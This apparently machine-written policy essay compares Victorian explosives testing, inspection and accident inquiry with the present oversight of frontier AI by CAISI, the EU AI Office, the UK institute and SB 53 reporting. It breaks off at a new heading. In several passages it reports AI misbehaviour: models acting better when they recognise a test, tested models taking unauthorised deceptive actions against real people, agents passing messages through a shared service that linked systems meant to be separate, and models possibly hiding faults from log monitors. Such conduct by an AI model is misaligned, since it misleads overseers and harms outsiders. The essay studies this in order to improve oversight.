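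Results also varied between galleries. Each gallery was fairly consistent, and they ranked explosives in much the same order, but the largest safe charge could differ by 50 per cent from one to another. Testers suspected various causes, from the freshness of the dust to the warmth of the sun on the tube. At Rotherham in early 1913, one manufacturer's two explosives did extremely well in trial shots with charges of 30 and 32 ounces. On another morning, small charges from the same batches set the dust on fire. The only difference Lewes could find was that the barometer had risen from 29.3 to 30.2 inches, which meant about 3 per cent more oxygen in each cubic foot of air. The Colliery Guardian reports that he asked what use the results were for a deep mine, where the pressure is higher still.

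The test did not cover some other dangers. Some explosives released spare oxygen, which Lewes feared might ignite the coal around the hole, though he admitted that he knew of no accidents from this. The gallery could not test for it because its cannon was made of steel. Other explosives gave off carbon monoxide, which is poisonous and makes dusty air easier to ignite, so a second shot soon after the first could be more dangerous than either would be alone. The gallery tested one shot at a time, so it could not detect this added danger.

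He also worried about how manufacturers would respond, because they could pass at Rotherham by cooling the explosion with ingredients that produced more carbon monoxide, which would reduce one danger and increase another. Many did change their recipes, though often by adding ordinary salt. Marshall's *Dictionary of Explosives* (1920) gives the example of Abbcite, which passed at Woolwich with no salt and at Rotherham with 23 per cent. Of the roughly one hundred British coal-mine explosives it lists, about three-quarters were no longer on the permitted list by 1920, including some that had passed the new test.

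### How governments test frontier models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does most of the pre-release testing of AI in the United States. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings and bring in experts from other agencies. They do not give CAISI the power to reject a model. It reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to change.

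A developer may give CAISI a version of its model with the safeguards reduced or removed, which is like testing an explosive without stemming. A model that normally refuses to help with an attack may seem harmless until someone gets past its safeguards, and testing it without them shows how much its safety depends on them. The version that the public will use also needs testing, because its safeguards may be weaker than the developer thinks.

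Companies can also submit models under the unpublished framework of August 2026, which relies on the classified benchmark of hacking ability ordered that June. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said that it defined neither term clearly. Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, rather than the earlier versions they had discussed in July. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and the developer's staff would have limited access to it.

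The framework appears to leave out models whose weights the developer publishes. This is strange, because testing before release is most useful for models that nobody can recall afterward. Some open developers dislike the exclusion because they fear customers will prefer models the government seems to have approved.

*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Part of the secrecy is defensible. The testers at Pittsburgh could publish their gas mixture, charge and pass mark because a manufacturer who knew them still had to make an explosive that didn't ignite the gas. An AI developer who knows the exact questions can train a model to do well or badly on them without changing much else. But a government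 can keep the questions secret and still publish which abilities it tests, what result causes concern and what happens next. The 1909 circular gave explosives manufacturers the equivalent information in a few pages.

AI tests can also harm outsiders. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, but according to Nolan its researchers did not fully understand why the models had moved on to real targets. The institute has since begun building network controls and real-time monitoring, whereas the explosives testing gallery at Pittsburgh had concrete barricades at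 its mouth from the beginning.

### Approval before release

Under approval regulation, a company cannot sell a product until it convinces a regulator that the product is safe. If the evidence is inconclusive, the product stays off the market. Medicine is the usual model. In 1937 an American company tested a new liquid drug for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The drug contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject the drug. Amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days and required evidence that the drug worked.

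*Certified Safe* (2024) tells this history and proposes a similar system for frontier models, based mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft. To get permission for a training run above a compute threshold, a developer would have to forecast the model's abilities and show that its security was adequate. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The regulator would then check the results and, if they were good enough, set the terms of the model's release.

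The best argument for putting the burden on developers is that they know far more about their models than anyone else does and have the most to gain from reading the evidence optimistically. The Pittsburgh results support this. Manufacturers chose which explosives to submit, presumably expecting them to pass, and 12 of the first 29 failed. *Permissible Explosives* (Perrott and Tolch, 1929) reports that some were still failing twenty years later, despite carefully controlled recipes. If companies with decades of experience misjudged a fairly simple chemical product that often, a developer's assurance about a new model deserves some scepticism.

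German mining law, by contrast, required mine owners to use "safety explosives" in dangerous mines but left them to find out which explosives qualified. The owners set up their own station at Gelsenkirchen, and their initiative led to firing without stemming years before the British government adopted the idea. Lewes thought the arrangement put the best experts to work and kept the responsibility on the owners. But the owners were buying explosives for their own mines and would suffer from a bad choice. An AI developer is more like the explosives manufacturer, because it sells the product and much of the harm would fall on strangers.

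Cost and delay are real objections to testing before sale, but good administration can reduce both. The gallery was expensive to run, so the Pittsburgh station screened explosives in the laboratory first and rejected the obviously unfit ones. It also tested products already on sale before new ones. This made inventors wait, but it was reasonable while unsafe explosives were in daily use. An AI regulator could run cheap automated tests on every model and save the long trials with human experts for models whose results suggested dangerous capabilities. The British complaint of 1901 was about explosives that had already passed and were waiting for paperwork. A deadline for the decision after the last test would have prevented that delay without weakening the test.

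Weak tests are a more serious problem, because approval may give people more confidence than the evidence supports. *Certified Safe* says the main difficulties include drawing up a complete set of safety requirements and devising reliable experiments to test each one. It also warns that a developer could use an unapproved model inside the company. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails less than once in a hundred attempts, testers need about 300 consecutive attempts without a failure. For once in a million, they need about three million, which is feasible for short questions but not for tasks that take the model a whole day. A popular model may handle millions of requests every day, so failures too rare for any practical test to detect would still happen often.

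### When the product can recognise the test

The Rotherham results show that an explosive sometimes behaves differently in a gallery than in a mine. The differences come from physical conditions such as the bore, the dust and the air pressure, not from any ability to detect where it is. Testers can measure these conditions, and when they recreate the right ones in the gallery, they get the same explosion that a miner would.

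A model responds to the wording of a task and to anything else it can see about its situation, including any signs that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that models took fewer forbidden covert actions when they recognised a situation as a test. A good result may therefore show only how a model behaves when it thinks someone is checking. The gallery's remedy of making the test harsher does not help much, because a model may find it easier to recognise an extreme or artificial situation as a test.

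This affects some results more than others. A model that breaks into a test network can clearly do so, but one that fails may not have tried properly. Tests of conduct, such as whether a model obeys its instructions when it could gain by ignoring them, are the hardest to rely on. A regulator would also need evidence of conduct from ordinary use inside the company, which is one reason some people propose placing evaluators there.

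An AI regulator can verify a product more reliably than a Victorian chemist could. A short digital fingerprint of the weights can prove that the model on sale is exactly the one the testers examined, and weights, unlike explosives, do not deteriorate in storage. But the developer's instructions to the model, the tools it can use and the filters around it can all change its behaviour while the weights stay the same. An approval modelled on section 106 would have to define these too, and would lapse if the developer changed them materially.

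Pittsburgh's limits on use are also worth copying. The 1909 circular warned that no explosive was "entirely safe under all the variable mining conditions", and it allowed miners only the amounts and detonators that the tests supported. A first approval for an AI model could likewise cover a limited number of users and a short list of tools. The developer would have to produce records of the model's behavior in real use before offering it more widely.

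## Inspecting the works

A factory licence set out how the occupier was supposed to make gunpowder, and the Home Office's tests showed how a sample of an explosive behaved. Under the 1875 Act, the government relied on its inspectors to find out what people did in the works from day to day.

Under the original text of section 53, the Home Secretary appointed the inspectors, assigned their duties and could remove them. The Treasury approved their salaries and Parliament paid them, so factories did not choose their inspectors or contribute to their wages.

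Section 54 barred people from serving as inspectors if they made, stored, carried, imported or dealt in explosives, held a patent on one, or had an indirect interest in the business. The quarrel over Frederick Abel's guncotton patent had shown why such a rule might be needed. But the rule covered only current interests, so a powder maker could become an inspector once he had sold his share of the firm, and an inspector could leave to work for a manufacturer.

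Section 55 let an inspector enter any factory, magazine or licensed store "at all times by day and night", provided he did not hold up the work unnecessarily. He could visit a registered shop only by day and at a reasonable hour. He could ask about anything that affected the safety of workers or the public, and take samples of explosives, their ingredients, or anything he believed to be either. The occupier had to provide whatever the inspector needed. Anyone who refused him entry or obstructed him risked a fine of up to £100, the same maximum as for a day of making gunpowder without a licence.

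### Dangers that no rule foresaw

Section 56 let an inspector act on dangers that no express provision of the Act covered. If he found something "unnecessarily dangerous or defective" that, in his opinion, tended to endanger the public or the workers, he could require the occupier to put it right without having to show that the occupier had broken a rule.

An occupier who disagreed could take the matter to arbitration. If he lost, or did not ask for arbitration in time, he had twenty days to comply before he became liable to a fine of up to £20 a day. A court could adjourn the case if he had made a real start on the work but needed longer, and he paid no fine if he then finished within a reasonable time. The procedure was evidently meant to get the danger removed, and to punish the occupier only if he failed to do so.

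Another clause, section 56, covered contracts that conflicted with an inspector's order. A powder maker might have promised a customer delivery by a certain date, or promised his landlord not to alter a building. The section let him carry out the order anyway, and protected him from any penalty under the contract as long as he had told the inspector about the contract in time.

The weakness of section 56 was that it gave the inspector no power to stop work immediately, so a dangerous practice could continue through the arbitration and for twenty days afterwards. British inspectors have had that power since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. They can ban an activity if it risks serious injury, and an employer who appeals must normally obey the ban in the meantime.

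Inspectors could also warn an occupier that a building stood too close to its neighbours. Under section 64, if an explosion later destroyed that building, the occupier could rebuild it only where the Home Secretary thought reasonable. This gave the government a slow way to correct the layout of the old factories, whose continuing certificates had let them keep their existing layouts.

Section 57 required the inspectors to report every year to the Home Secretary. The report went before both Houses of Parliament, so a minister could not easily withhold an embarrassing one.

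### Majendie and his colleagues

Vivian Majendie was the government's chief inspector from 1871 until he died in 1898. He had served with the Royal Artillery in the Crimea and India, then spent ten years at the Royal Arsenal in Woolwich, where the army made its ammunition. He investigated the explosions at Stowmarket and Regent's Park, helped frame the 1875 Act, and published a guide to it two years later. After the bombing of Victoria Station in 1884, he disarmed a clockwork bomb that could have gone off at any moment.

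He had only a few fellow inspectors, among them Cundill and Thomson, the artillery officers who compiled the dictionary of explosives. A consulting chemist, August Dupré, analysed samples for them.

Such a small staff could manage because the Act gave much of the routine work to others. Section 58 let the Board of Trade give its railway and shipping inspectors the same powers as the explosives inspectors over explosives on railways, canals and ships. Section 59 let the Home Secretary do the same for mines inspectors, who already visited the mines where owners kept blasting powder. Local authority officers checked shops, small stores and small firework factories, and could demand to see every container and take samples. Majendie's staff could then concentrate on the other factories and the large magazines, where expert knowledge mattered most.

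The Home Office had specialist inspectors to advise it in 1910, but it still made the mistake of exempting TNT from the Act, seven years before the Silvertown explosion. Inspectors visited factories only occasionally, so they could not guarantee that a factory kept to its licence between visits. In 1916, for example, a magazine at Low Moor was overfilled.

### Inspecting nearly nine thousand licence holders

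In the United States, ATF has a much larger job. ATF's *Fact Sheet*, updated in June 2026, reports 8,955 federal explosives licensees and permittees and describes inspections of their magazines and records "on a regular basis". In effect, federal law requires an inspection at least every three years, because a full licence lasts that long and ATF must inspect the applicant's storage before issuing or renewing one, with some exceptions for holders of limited permits. That implies roughly 3,000 inspections a year, or about twelve every working day.

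Between official visits, the owner must check each magazine for signs of a break-in at least every seven days. Over three years, the owner makes about 156 checks for each one by the government.

ATF inspectors check the magazine's locks, construction and distance from other buildings, and compare the stock with the owner's records. Common faults include incomplete records and counts that do not match. A mismatch may be the first sign that a case of dynamite is missing.

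This system suits explosives magazines because they change little in three years. A frontier AI developer may release several models in one year and change its internal network even more often. There are far fewer frontier developers than explosives licensees, but each developer needs much closer attention.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting a team of them without waiting for its competitors. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. He gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an example of a suitable evaluator.

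Having an evaluator work in the building every week is better than inspection under section 55 in one respect. A powder inspector saw the factory only on the day he called, and the foreman could tidy up once the inspector reached the gate. The evaluator can watch a decision develop, talk to the people who disagree with it, and notice when a planned test is quietly dropped.

Outside evaluators have a much weaker legal position. Anthropic decides whom to admit, and because its commitment is voluntary, it could change or end the arrangement. Payment also matters. At least until 2025, METR declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepted free use of their models. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company's goodwill to be admitted again the next year.

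Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The largest national banks in the United States have resident examiners, paid for partly by fees from the banks. Unlike METR's staff, these examiners are public officials with legal authority. Banking also shows that inspectors can get too close to the companies they inspect. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Under American law, senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have examined. The nuclear regulator, which also keeps inspectors on site, normally moves them to another plant after seven years at most.

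OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 also relied on an outside evaluator, with no power to block a release.

### The White House accord

The voluntary accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies. Its signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it gains access to computer systems in unintended ways.
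2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the problems are fixed.

Large companies normally organise financial audits this way, and the design is sensible for finding ordinary carelessness. But the company presumably hires and pays the auditor, who reports to the company's directors. The accord does not give any government official a copy of the report or the power to act on it. A Victorian equivalent would have been a powder mill that hired its own inspector and had him report to the owner's partners.

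President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The accord allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. If they do, the most useful change would be to send the auditor's report to a public authority as well.

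### The European AI Office

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over frontier models, and its AI Office does the technical work. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

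The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and they must be independent of every AI provider, a requirement close to section 54. The Commission can then order changes or a withdrawal under Article 93. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

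These articles work by formal request, so the developer knows what the office wants and has time to prepare. An inspector under section 55 could arrive without warning, even at two in the morning. Advance notice matters less when the office is examining the finished model, which it can test at length, than when it is examining what staff were doing the week before, because they can stop once the request arrives.

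### Britain's institute and the clause of October 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute is an expert public body without comparable powers. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's statement to Parliament on 12 October. The minister told MPs that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess their own models. Yet the same statement describes weeks of talks with the companies and the American government to "retain access" to new models before release, whereas Majendie could enter a Victorian powder mill without a minister negotiating for him.

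A week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow.

In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), Elle Smith reads the clause very broadly. She says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and impose sanctions if they refused. She complains that the government introduced these powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, when Parliament had little time to examine them. By her own account, though, the clause would apply to a developer through its customers. If an energy company or a data centre used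 a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. This is narrower than a general power over AI, but it would probably cover a developer whose models are used across the economy.

The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Six days earlier, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British law on AI safety. These include no legal right of access to models, no power to halt their use, and weak protection for whistleblowers. The report points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the developer's.

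Ministers had been considering a power to restrict dangerous systems since at least early September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. Members of the House of Lords were asking for an emergency "kill switch" at about the same time, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, called for independent researchers to have access to advanced models before they go on sale, and compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement to test models before release. He argued that if Britain alone passed a law, it could lose access to technology developed overseas (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*,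 2026). He preferred to rely on regulators in each sector (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026), and said it was not as easy as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

Strictly speaking, this is consistent with the October clause, since a government can refuse to test every model before release and still want the power to inspect one that runs part of the electricity grid. But it leaves the institute dependent on invitations for its most important work.

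Reynolds points out that frontier AI developers could avoid British inspection by releasing a model everywhere except Britain. Parliament did not have to consider this in 1875, because the powder mills that Majendie inspected were in Britain and their owners could not move them abroad. Most of these developers have their headquarters in the United States or China (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American).

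There is little evidence that this would happen often. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union. Britain had no frontier AI law then, and the European Union had a demanding one. The difference is only four percentage points, which is a rough guide to how many more releases such a law might delay or prevent.

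| Arrangement | Who appoints and pays | What inspectors can see | Who gets the report | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1875 Act | The Home Secretary appoints; Parliament pays | The whole works, day or night, with samples | The Home Secretary and Parliament | Nobody immediately under section 56; the inspector can require a remedy |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic chooses whom to admit | Models, training and safety practices | No law names a recipient | Anthropic |
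| White House accord | The company, presumably | The company's safety controls | A committee of the company's board | The company |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission, from public funds | Documents, models and source code, on request | The Commission | The Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Models that developers agree to share | The government and the developer | The developer |
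| UK clause, as Smith reads it | The British government | Companies and models that supply essential services | The government | Details left to later rules; sanctions for refusal |

### Could a small expert staff inspect AI developers?

Finding enough inspectors is not the main obstacle. Britain's institute already has many times more specialists than Majendie had. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so assigning ten inspectors to each would take sixty people.

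Metreweli contrasted the institute's budget of £80 million a year with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, which is more than 25,000 times as much. Much of that spending goes on chips and buildings that inspectors do not need to match, but they do need a lot of computing power to test a model properly. Section 55 made the occupier provide the means for his own inspection, and the law could likewise require a developer to set aside computing time for inspectors.

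Hiring inspectors is harder because developers can pay an experienced researcher several times what a civil servant earns, often partly in shares. Applied literally, section 54's ban on any indirect interest might disqualify someone whose pension fund holds Google stock. A modern rule should exempt diversified funds but require inspectors to sell direct holdings, though selling may take time if the company is private.

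People also move between the companies, the government and the institutes that advise it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how California should implement its frontier AI law, lists one author who has since joined Anthropic, an adviser who has joined OpenAI, and another author who now works at the California office that receives reports of AI incidents. These moves aren't improper, and a regulator that refused to hire anyone from the industry would have few people who understood it. But an inspector who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. A waiting period like the one for bank examiners would help, though the government would probably have to pay inspectors more to compensate.

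Inspection could also expose trade secrets. An evaluator with an employee's access would learn training methods that competitors and foreign governments would pay a great deal for, and one who inspected several developers would know all their secrets. Evaluators would need security checks, and should work on the company's own machines so that they take no data away. But the developer should not be able to use confidentiality to suppress a finding. The regulator could receive the full report and the public could receive a version without the trade secrets, along the lines of section 57.

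### What there is to see

An inspector could see a good deal by walking round an explosives works. At Silvertown, for example, the evidence of carelessness was lying on the floor. An inspector walking round a data centre could not tell whether the model being trained there was dangerous, because the computers would look and sound the same either way.

An AI inspector would therefore spend most of an inspection reading records and talking to staff. The inspector would want to know which training runs were under way, which unreleased models employees were using, who could copy the weights, what the monitoring systems had reported, and what anyone had done in response. Interviews matter because engineers often know about a problem before anyone writes it down. The committee's concern about whistleblowers belongs with inspection for the same reason.

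A developer might leave a training run out of its records. Inspectors could look for this by comparing the chip-hours available with the chip-hours recorded, much as ATF inspectors look for missing dynamite by comparing the stock with the ledger. Ten thousand chips running for thirty days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the recorded jobs account for only 6.5 million, the inspector can ask what happened to the other 700,000. The chips may have been idle or broken, which electricity records should help to show. If they were working at the rate of a typical H100, the missing hours would amount to about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold. The method works well for finding large secret training runs but poorly for small ones.

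The equivalent of a sample would be a log of what a model did during a task. There are far too many logs for people to read. When OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on one mathematics problem, an inspector who spent five minutes on each agent's log would have needed more than a hundred working days. Inspectors will have to use AI to pick out suspicious logs. They should not rely only on the developer's newest model, since it might share the faults they are looking for, or even hide them. An older model, or one from another company, would be safer, though probably less capable.

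Section 56 may be the most useful part of the inspection system to copy, because AI developers keep discovering dangers that no rule covers. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents passed messages through a shared internal service. Having such a service broke no safety rule, but an inspector who noticed that it joined systems meant to be separate could have required the company to fix the problem.

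The power would need to work faster than it did for gunpowder, because an AI agent can do a lot of damage in twenty days. An official should be able to suspend a particular run or use of a model at once, with a quick appeal afterwards, as British safety inspectors can with a dangerous machine. The protection for contracts would then be essential, because a developer ordered to suspend a model may have promised thousands of customers that it would always be available.

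Private evaluators should not hold this power. They could report their findings to a public inspector, who would decide whether to act and would answer for the decision. Arbitration is the difficult part. Engineers who disagreed about a powder mill could measure the building and refer to fifty years of explosions, but AI researchers may have no agreed test for whether a model is trying to deceive its developer. Most of the people qualified to judge such a dispute will also have worked for one of the companies involved.

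## Investigating accidents

Explosions continued at explosives works after 1875, despite licensing and inspection. Sections 63 to 66 of the 1875 Act set out what had to happen after an explosion.

Under section 63, as published on the UK's official legislation website, the occupier of a factory, magazine or store had to tell the Home Secretary "forthwith" about any explosion or fire there, even if it hurt nobody. A shopkeeper had to report only accidents that killed or injured someone. On a cart or boat, the duty covered deaths and injuries, and also any explosion or fire if the cargo included more than half a ton of gunpowder. The maximum penalty for not reporting was £20. Inspectors could learn as much from a fire that burned itself out in a powder mill as from one that reached the magazine, so it was sensible to make occupiers report both.

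Section 64 restricted rebuilding after an accident. Owners needed the Home Secretary's permission to rebuild or restock a magazine, although in the old factories he could only dictate the site and the precautions. If one accident destroyed two or more buildings in a factory, the owner could rebuild only one of them without permission, presumably because such an accident was a sign that they stood too close together. This limit did not apply to the old factories' powder-grinding mills, and it applied to their other buildings only if an inspector had already warned that these were too near each other.

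Section 65 dealt with inquests, in which a coroner and a jury inquire into a sudden death. After an explosion, the coroner could have the victim identified and buried, but then had to adjourn until a government inspector or someone else sent by the Home Secretary could attend. The inspector could question any witness, which mattered because few jurors would have known how guncotton decomposes. If only one person had died and the coroner had given 48 hours' notice, the jury could vote to continue without the inspector. If evidence of neglect emerged when no inspector was present, the coroner had to report it to the Home Secretary.

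The Home Secretary could order an inspector to inquire into the cause of any accident. For a serious accident, section 66 let him order a formal investigation in open court. The people conducting it could enter any building they needed to see, summon witnesses, demand books and papers, and take evidence on oath. The government paid the costs. Anyone who ignored a summons without a reasonable excuse risked a fine of £10, and anyone who withheld a document risked up to £10 a day. Both kinds of inquiry ended in a report on the causes, which the Home Secretary had to make public, though he could choose how.

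Section 66 did not stop prosecutors from using what a witness had admitted, so a foreman who had broken a rule had good reason to say as little as possible.

### The guncotton at Stowmarket

On 11 August 1871, about 130 people were working at the Prentice family's guncotton factory in Stowmarket, Suffolk. Three magazines at one end of the site held roughly ten tons of guncotton. Shortly after two o'clock, when the workers had just come back from lunch, the magazines exploded. The blast left a hole nearly 100 feet across, damaged nearby houses, and rattled windows in Diss, about 17 miles away.

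Fire then spread through the works. For most of an hour, people including members of the Prentice family carried boxes of guncotton away from the flames. At about three o'clock the packing sheds blew up as well, killing two of the Prentices. The explosions killed 28 people in all, many of them children and young adults, and injured about 70.

The inquest opened the next day and sat eight times, ending on 6 September. The government offered a £100 reward for information about the cause, and Majendie held his own inquiry.

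The factory used Frederick Abel's process, which was supposed to wash out the acid that makes guncotton unstable. As guncotton breaks down, it gives off heat and more acid, which speed up the breakdown. In a large store the heat cannot easily escape, and the guncotton may eventually catch fire.

One explanation was that the summer heat had set off the guncotton in the magazines. Heat alone was almost certainly not enough, because well-washed guncotton does not catch fire below about 150°C. But a hot spell could have ignited badly washed guncotton, and there was evidence of dirty conditions and a disregard for safety at the factory. The jury instead blamed sulphuric acid that had been added to the guncotton after it passed the government's tests.

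Both explanations attribute the explosion to acid in the guncotton, but they differ on how it got there. Either the company was to blame for washing the guncotton badly, or someone added acid later through malice or extraordinary carelessness. The jury presumably reasoned that guncotton that had passed the tests must have been clean at the time, but chemists tested only samples and could have missed a badly washed batch. Bad washing followed by hot weather seems the more likely cause, since it doesn't require a culprit and nobody ever found one. Nobody can settle the question now, because the explosion destroyed the guncotton that investigators would have needed to test.

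The jury also recommended that guncotton works should not stand near a town and should be under constant government inspection. Both recommendations were good whichever explanation was right, so an accident inquiry can be useful even if it doesn't settle the cause. The company rebuilt the factory in 1872 to a different design. The 1875 Act later dealt with both points, though its inspectors only visited factories and were not stationed there. The government's Forensic Explosives Laboratory, which still examines the remains of bombs, traces its history to Majendie's inquiry.

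### Building 602

On 10 October 2025, at 7.47 a.m., explosions destroyed Building 602 at Accurate Energetic Systems, an explosives manufacturer in McEwen, Tennessee, killing all 16 people inside. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board published its findings up to that point in a March update, *Fatal Explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems* (2026).

Workers in the building made boosters, the charges that miners use to set off less sensitive blasting explosives. They melted TNT-based mixtures in steam-heated kettles, scooped out the liquid with plastic pitchers, and poured it by hand into tubes. The company allowed up to 50 people and 30,000 pounds of explosives in the building, a weight limit based on the distance to other structures. The building held about 24,600 pounds that morning and was within both limits when it blew up. The distance may well have saved lives elsewhere on the site, where seven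 people reported injuries and nine other buildings were damaged, but it could not protect the people in the room.

Craters in the foundation and the pattern of debris suggest that the first explosion happened on the ground floor and set off most of the rest. In March the board had not yet established what caused the first explosion, but its update describes some possible hazards. An impact of 1 to 1.6 joules, which the board compares to dropping a phone from two and a half feet, can set off molten TNT. Solid TNT takes nearly 19 joules. Some of the raw material was old military explosive, in which workers regularly found screws, rocks and bottle caps. They picked these out by eye and used magnets to catch the iron and steel. The board has not said that any of these hazards caused the explosion.

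The board knows far more about the last minutes in Building 602 than Majendie could have known about Stowmarket. Surveillance footage showed what each of the ten operators was doing between 7.30 and 7.47. For example, two were pouring from one kettle, and one was repacking the previous day's boosters because the shift was short of packing material.

Several agencies had reasons to investigate. ATF and the FBI responded first, and Tennessee's workplace safety agency opened an inspection that was still going on in March. On 27 October, 17 days after the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025) announced that it was sending a team and explained that ATF had controlled access to the site until recently.

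### Finding causes without punishing anyone

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 to find out why chemical accidents happen. The board does not look for crimes, as the FBI does, or fine companies, as a workplace safety agency can. It can summon witnesses and documents, and it publishes findings and recommendations, but it cannot order a company to change anything. American law also bars people from using its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages over the accident. Its chairman, Steve Owens, said its purpose in Tennessee was to learn "how and why this horrific event occurred", according to Indian Chemical News' *CSB releases update on deadly explosions at Tennessee explosives plant* (2026).

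Investigation is kept separate from punishment because investigators need people to admit mistakes. An operator who dropped a tool into a kettle last month, without causing harm, may know exactly what caused this month's accident. They are more likely to talk to someone who cannot punish anybody. The protection is only partial, because other agencies may be questioning the same people about the same accident.

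The board's position has been insecure. *Why the Chemical Safety Board Matters*, in the factory managers' trade magazine IMPO, discusses the Trump administration's plan to end the board's funding and who would replace it. News releases from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board show that it was still working in late 2026. It issued a final report in August on a fatal explosion at U.S. Steel's Clairton works a year earlier, and a safety video on 12 November.

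### When AI developers must report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. O'Melveny, a law firm, lists four kinds:

- Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
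- A model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.

The second has a very high threshold. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under the statute as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report could fit on one page. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the required contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

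The public will not see these reports, which are exempt from public-records laws (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). From January 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary each year, but there are so few frontier developers that readers may often be able to guess the company. The 1875 Act, by contrast, required the government to publish the report of every inquiry.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

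The *Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply, defines "undue delay" in days. A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The developer must also send updates and a final report with its own analysis of the root cause. Developers can choose to show compliance in another way instead, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

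### The Hugging Face incident

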